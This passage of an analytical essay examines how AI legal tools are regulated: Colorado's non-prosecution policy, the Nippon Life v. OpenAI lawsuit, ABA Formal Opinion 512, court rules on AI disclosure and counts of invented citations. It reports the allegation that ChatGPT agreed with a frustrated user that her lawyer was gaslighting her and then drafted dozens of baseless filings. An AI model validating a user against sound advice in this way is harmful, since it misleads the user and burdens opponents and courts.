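Jessica Yates, who heads the office, told the ABA Journal that the policy is meant for people representing themselves, for example against a landlord or an insurance company (*Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*). An eviction chatbot that would face months of vetting in Utah could therefore open in Colorado as soon as its developer had arranged the supervision and notices. But the policy does not have the force of law, and the office can change it. The conditions IAALS lists do not include a register, so Colorado may struggle to learn which tools relied on the policy and how their users fared. That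 could leave the evaluation with even less data than Utah's.

Lucian Pera, a Tennessee lawyer who writes on professional responsibility, prefers a statutory exemption like the one in Texas. It would give developers more certainty than Colorado's policy but the public less protection, because no lawyer would have to review the tool. Utah may adopt a similar approach. According to the Utah Supreme Court's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026), the justices seemed interested in exempting some AI from the unauthorized-practice rules and open to using disclaimers. The working group invited Yates to speak in May and had a draft report to discuss on 2 September.

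A bill introduced in the New York Senate in 2025, S7263, takes the opposite approach. It would make a chatbot's owner liable for damages if the chatbot gave a substantive answer that only a licensed person may legally give, in law, medicine or other professions. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not protect the owner, so the notice that exempts a program in Texas would not be a defence in New York. A company with one chatbot for the whole country would have good reason to make it refuse legal questions.

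Neither Colorado nor Texas requires anyone to show that a tool gives good answers. Independent certification, which Linna suggested in his 2020 draft, could address this if a state exempted only tools that had passed a published test. According to Indisputably's *IAALS Publishes Report on AI for Consumer-Facing Legal Services*, IAALS recommends starting with experimentation, education and consumer protection, and adopting formal rules later based on what regulators learn. In the meantime, states that want to follow Colorado can use the *Non-Prosecution Policy Toolkit* (2026) from IAALS and the Duke Center on Law & Tech.

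### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

All of these schemes aim to protect the person who uses the tool, but in Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI, the party claiming harm is the user's opponent.

Graciela Dela Torre had a dispute over long-term disability benefits with Nippon Life, her employer's insurer. According to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), Nippon alleges that she settled in January 2024 and signed a release giving up further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he said the release ruled it out. She then uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT said he was, so she dismissed her lawyers and used it to draft a motion to reopen the case.

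She then filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, according to the complaint quoted in the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. When the court refused to reopen the case, she used ChatGPT to start a new one. Nippon says she made more than 60 filings in total, which contained an invented citation and unsupported accusations against one of its in-house lawyers.

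Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. The complaint, Nippon Life (2026), claims under Illinois law that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, practised law without a licence, and is responsible for an abuse of the legal process. Zeller, a technology company's general counsel, says Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT is a tool that improves access to justice, that it does not practise law, and that it cannot have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and is responsible for it as a product. Nippon has also cited OpenAI's account of a hacking incident, which described the company's AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. The case was still pending on 9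 October 2026, when Kalish's article appeared. Linna does not appear to have commented on the case.

The alleged events do not fit the usual argument for opening the market, which is that people would otherwise go without legal help. Dela Torre had a lawyer, and if the allegations are true, his advice was sound and ChatGPT's responses led her to reject it. But Illinois's UPL rules, which were in force throughout, did not prevent the alleged events or keep ChatGPT from being available.

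Registration alone would probably have made little difference. If Illinois had required OpenAI to register, a regulator using Utah's definitions would have looked for harm to consumers, and the consumer here was not complaining. Utah's three harms do not include Nippon's legal bills or the court's time, and Colorado's policy also refers to harm to the people who use the service. A regulator that also took complaints from opponents and judges might have noticed a pattern after the first dozen filings, though opponents would have a motive to complain about any tool that helped the other side.

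Testing might have done more if the testers had thought to play a frustrated client who shows the chatbot correct advice from a lawyer and invites it to disagree. A good answer would explain what a release does, mention the narrow grounds on which courts set one aside, and ask whether any applied. Testing could also reduce invented citations. It would be less likely to catch the effect of 60 filings, because each might look acceptable by itself.

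Liability comes too late to spare Nippon its costs, but it could give OpenAI a reason to prevent similar cases. Its effect would depend on which claim succeeded. To win a product-defect claim, Nippon would have to show that ChatGPT performed badly and that this caused the loss, whereas the UPL claim requires showing only that ChatGPT practised law. If Nippon won the UPL claim, a chatbot that correctly told a tenant which defence to raise could be just as unlawful as one that encouraged a hopeless motion.

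The choice of statute also matters. Kalish considers Illinois's 1917 ban on corporations practising law the obvious statute to use against a company, but Nippon relied on an older act aimed at unlicensed individuals. The judge could reject the unauthorized-practice claim because that act does not fit a company's software, without deciding whether Illinois law allows a chatbot to give legal advice.

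## What should lawyers and judges have to do when they use generative AI?

Dela Torre had no licence to lose when she filed ChatGPT's work in court, but a lawyer who did the same could lose theirs. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, Linna argued that the conduct rules behind that threat could already require lawyers to find out whether their AI tools work, if someone spelled out what the rules mean for software. He went through the American Bar Association's (ABA's) Model Rules one duty at a time.

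### Linna's reading of the Model Rules

Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to be competent, and since 2012 an ABA comment on the rule has defined this to include keeping up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. By June 2021, 39 jurisdictions had adopted the comment. It doesn't specify what a lawyer must know about any particular tool. Linna found more concrete guidance in a 2009 ruling in which Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck berated lawyers for choosing keywords to search electronic documents without testing them. Linna took it to mean that lawyers must evaluate the technology they use. That extends a ruling about keywords only slightly, since a lawyer who trusts an untested chatbot is also guessing. Because the comment covers benefits as well as risks, a lawyer who refuses even to look at AI may also fall short.

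Under Rules 5.1 and 5.3, partners must make reasonable efforts to see that the lawyers and staff under them meet professional standards. Linna reads Rule 5.3 as covering help from AI. A partner learns a junior lawyer's weak points by reading their work, and the nearest equivalent for an AI tool is to test it.

Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to consult clients about how they will do the work. Linna thought this meant discussing a tool's risks and limits and sometimes telling the client about a decision not to use AI. Some commentators wanted lawyers to get informed consent before using AI at all. In his 2020 draft, Linna replied that this could set "too high a bar". Lawyers don't ask clients for permission to run a spell checker. In the published article, he added that a lawyer arguably needs no approval at all if tests consistently show a tool to be reliable and free of particular risks. But he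 also said hardly anyone was running such tests, so in 2021 this exception would have covered very few tools.

Rule 1.5 forbids unreasonable fees, and Linna's reading of it counts most directly against lawyers who avoid AI. If a lawyer spent 40 hours on work that software would have cut to ten, the client could argue that the lawyer charged too much. Linna made the same point about malpractice, saying that a lawyer might be liable for failing to use AI as well as for using it carelessly. Either claim against a lawyer who didn't use AI would need evidence that the tool could have done the job properly, so a client would have trouble winning without the sort of testing Linna wants.

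Testing how well an AI tool performs helps least with confidentiality (Rule 1.6), because a tool can find every clause in a contract and still leak the text. Linna wanted lawyers to get informed consent before using a client's information to develop an AI tool, and to tell the client if the tool would also serve others. Someone might be able to reverse-engineer the information from the tool, and a lawyer who doesn't understand how the tool works can't explain that risk.

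### From Resolution 112 to Formal Opinion 512

In August 2019 the ABA's House of Delegates, which sets the association's policy, adopted Resolution 112, urging courts and lawyers to address the ethical and legal issues that AI raises. The accompanying report suggested that lawyers might be in more danger of using AI too little than of relying on it too much. The report also called for a working group, which Linna joined, to write guidelines.

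The group's draft, which never reached the House of Delegates, asked lawyers and courts to investigate whether a tool works, to rely only on tools adequately tested for bias, and to require the operators of their AI tools to provide evaluations.

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI. The opinion interprets the existing rules, and neither it nor the rules directly bind anyone. Linna does not appear to have commented on it publicly.

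The opinion comes closest to Linna on verification. It says that lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many contracts may not have to read them all after testing the tool on a smaller set and finding the summaries accurate. This is a loose test of effectiveness because the opinion does not say how many contracts to check. If a lawyer checks 20 summaries picked at random, a tool that gets 14 percent of summaries wrong has about a one in twenty chance of showing no mistakes. In a set of 1,000 contracts, that tool would get about 140 summaries wrong. To rule out an error rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the lawyer would have to check about 300 summaries without finding a mistake.

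The opinion also lets lawyers rely on their past experience with a tool. It does not require them to get test results from the vendor, although the working group's abandoned draft would have. A solo lawyer can't realistically check 300 summaries, but a vendor could do it once for all its customers, so the draft's requirement was more practical than it may look.

Both Linna and the opinion reject a requirement to ask the client about every use of AI. Linna's exception depends on whether the tool works, while the opinion focuses more on where the client's information goes. It requires informed consent before a lawyer puts that information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter does not count as consent. It also expects lawyers to consult the client when AI output will influence a significant decision, such as whether to settle. The two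 positions are closer than they first seem, because Linna had asked for consent when a tool is developed with client data, and a chatbot that trains on its users' questions arguably uses client data this way every time someone uses it.

Linna and the ABA opinion differ more on fees. Suppose a contract review takes ten hours by hand at $300 an hour, or two hours with AI, including the time to check the output. Under the opinion, a lawyer who uses AI should bill $600 for the two hours, and keeping an old flat fee may be unreasonable if the work now takes much less time. Linna was asking about the lawyer who ignores AI and bills $3,000. The opinion accepts that competence may eventually require AI for some tasks, but its advice on fees is mostly about lawyers who have adopted it. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* welcomes the opinion for treating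 AI as a legitimate tool but says it "misfires" on fees. One problem in this example is that adopting AI reduces the lawyer's fee by $2,400, while a lawyer who doesn't adopt it loses nothing unless a client complains.

State bars have mostly continued to interpret their existing rules. According to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026), Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01 explains how existing duties apply to generative AI and to agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves, but creates no new duties. California updated its guidance in May 2026, and Dent (2026), in *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*, also describes proposed rule changes. NetForLawyers, which keeps a list of state ethics opinions, summarizes the California update as requiring lawyers to manually review any AI-generated filing or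 decision.

Manual review is a sensible rule for a ten-page brief but a poor one for document review, where the software is useful because nobody reads everything. Linna's approach would let lawyers read less when the software has tested well, and Opinion 512's contract example supports doing the same.

### Bans and certificates

Judges have their own powers over court filings. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Some judges then issued standing orders, general instructions to everyone who files in their courts. A few banned generative AI, while others told filers to disclose its use or certify that they had checked its work.

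The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a certification rule for its whole territory. Lawyers and people representing themselves would have had to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). The court dropped the idea in 2024 and reminded filers that they were responsible for accuracy anyway.

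Linna told the Illinois legislators in 2023 that such bans and certificates were overbroad and "the wrong direction". An order that covers all "AI" could apply to an ordinary legal search engine. He pointed out that lawyers made mistakes in briefs long before ChatGPT, and said judges should use technology to analyse the briefs they receive. He now makes this case to judges through a training programme in Illinois and in sessions elsewhere. On an episode of Seyfarth's podcast published on 4 February 2026, he said that judges with disclosure policies always laugh when he asks whether they think the people who file invented cases are reading their standing orders.

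Illinois has adopted a policy much like the one Linna wanted. The state's Supreme Court set up a task force of judges, lawyers, court staff and others in early 2024, and Illinois Supreme Court (2024) announced the resulting policy that December. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to 2Civility's *Illinois Supreme Court Releases Policy on AI in State Courts*. Under the policy, lawyers, litigants, judges and their staff may use AI if they comply with legal and ethical standards, and disclosure "should not be required in a pleading". Linna had argued for this in Illinois a year earlier, though that doesn't show that he influenced the court.

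The Illinois Supreme Court also wrote in its policy that it will not tolerate unsubstantiated or deliberately misleading AI content that prejudices litigants or obscures the truth. To enforce this, it relies on Rule 137, which long predates ChatGPT. In its *ISC AI Policy Bench Card* (2024), a short guide for judges, the court reminds them that anyone who signs a filing certifies under this rule that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe the filing has a basis in fact and law. A separate AI certificate would largely repeat that promise. Judges can sanction both lawyers and self-represented people for breaking the rule.

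### The judges' case for disclosure

Judges who want disclosure have a real problem, because a clerk, a judge or an opposing lawyer has to spend time looking for every invented case. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes this burden on federal courts that already have too few judges and a backlog of cases. It cites 712 decisions worldwide about invented material, roughly 90 percent of them from 2025.

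That count comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. The database had grown to 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. But the quarterly numbers fell during the year, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered.

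The decline is probably real, though the latest figure may rise as he finds more decisions. The database includes only cases that a court noticed and wrote about. Even so, the third quarter of 2026 had about five times as many cases as the whole period before 2025.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counts 1,058 US cases in the database at the start of June. About 60 percent came from people representing themselves and 40 percent, or roughly 420 cases, from lawyers. Stanford CIS (2025) had found only 114 cases involving US legal professionals in its study of the same database.

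For self-represented people, the best argument for a certificate is that it warns them. Someone who has never hired a lawyer may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and won't learn this from Rule 137's language about "reasonable inquiry." Linna's joke about standing orders is a good objection to putting the warning in a document on a judge's web page, but a weaker one to putting one plain sentence next to the signature on the filing form, where everyone has to look. Illinois could print such a warning without asking anyone to disclose anything.

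Disclosure could also show a busy clerk which filings to check first, though this would have worked better when few people used AI. Hicks cites a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96 percent of summer associates, the law students who work at firms between academic years, said they used AI at work. If nearly every honest filer discloses AI use, the clerk learns very little from the disclosure, and the filings most in need of checking may come from people who didn't disclose it. Linna has the stronger argument here, although he has offered no data on whether courts that require certificates see fewer invented cases. A researcher could probably find out by comparing courts, since so many different standing orders are in force.

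### What software can catch

Linna proposes instead that courts use software to check citations, which is now cheap for the simplest kind of error. Free Law Project, the nonprofit for which Hicks writes, offers free tools that compare AI's work with real court records, and a court could run a similar check on every brief as it arrives. The check would work whether or not the filer had read the standing order or told the truth about using AI.

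But checking only whether a case exists will miss a false account of a real one. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. In January the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with generative AI and had not verified the citations. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases.

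To catch a false description like this, someone has to open the decision and compare it with the brief. Software can help by finding the relevant passage, and AI may do more of the comparison as it improves, but a court would want to know how often such a tool misses a false description and how often it flags an accurate one. Linna's demand for evaluations of effectiveness applies to the remedy he proposes here. A certificate would not have caught the error either, and would have been another false statement for the lawyer to correct.

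### Processes and blame

On Seyfarth's podcast, Linna objected to the common view that invented citations are just lazy lawyering. He contrasted law firms with Toyota, where a worker who spots a defect and stops the assembly line gets credit. Lawyers, he said, tell the person who made the mistake that they should have checked five times. He wants processes that produce good work in the first place, including software designed to reduce user errors.

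Leiske v. Kidd is a difficult case for this view. Brinsa reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. On paper, the firm had done what most ethics guidance recommends. Linna could fairly answer that a policy and a training session are not a process in Toyota's sense, because neither stops a lawyer from filing a bad brief. A firm could require a second person to open every cited case before filing, and could thank anyone who found a mistake then.

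The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm. That may have been fair to a firm that had tried, but penalizing only the lawyer gives the firm little reason to add the second check. Rule 5.1 already makes partners responsible for having effective measures, so courts that agree with Linna could ask a firm to describe its process and sanction it if it has none.

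Blaming individuals still has some use. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* covers a California lawyer who put fictitious citations and holdings in three filings in a Massachusetts insurance case. The judge removed him from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. A better process doesn't seem like a sufficient response to someone who does this three times. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* found that US courts had fined at least 24 people representing themselves by March 2026, more than half of them since December. Charlotin told Bloomberg that many of them were also vexatious litigants, and that the invented citations were often only one factor in the penalty.

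### When judges use AI

Linna is as interested in how judges might use AI as in what they should forbid. In his 2023 testimony, he wanted judges to use it to help draft opinions. On the podcast, he said that most cases come before state judges, some of whom have practically no resources, and that of course they already use AI. He thinks the vast majority do so responsibly, but he gave no evidence, and Bloomberg Government reports that some judges have made mistakes using AI too. An invented case in a ruling can do more damage than one in a brief, because the ruling decides the dispute unless someone appeals.

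Linna's main example was Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who has written about consulting ChatGPT on what words mean. In one case, Newsom asked whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In another, he asked about the phrase "physically restrained" in a sentencing guideline. ChatGPT's answers did not decide either case. In the second, Newsom disclosed that he had asked the same question more than once and got different answers. Linna joked that if he had been Newsom's clerk, he would have told him not to disclose that, then praised Newsom's openness.

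The praise is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of disclosure, but there is a good reason to treat judges differently. A judge can check a lawyer's brief against the cited cases without knowing how the lawyer wrote it. The parties can check a judge's citations in the same way, but if a chatbot's answer influenced how the judge interpreted a word, they cannot challenge that influence unless the judge discloses it. Linna has not said whether he would require judges to disclose such influence, but the duties of testing and transparency in his 2023 testimony extend to government bodies, which seem to include courts.

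Few state courts could afford such tests. Linna contrasted them with a court in Shenzhen, China, which by his account took 12 judges off the bench for a year to work with a technology company on a language model. A judge there makes the decision, the model writes a first draft of the opinion, and the judge revises it. Linna saw no reason an American court couldn't do the same, but he had never heard of one getting the money. Poor, the podcast's host, expected AI to help people file more cases and exercise their rights. Linna agreed that this would be good "if the courts are prepared for it", and said that legislatures would eventually have to pay, with help from large foundations.
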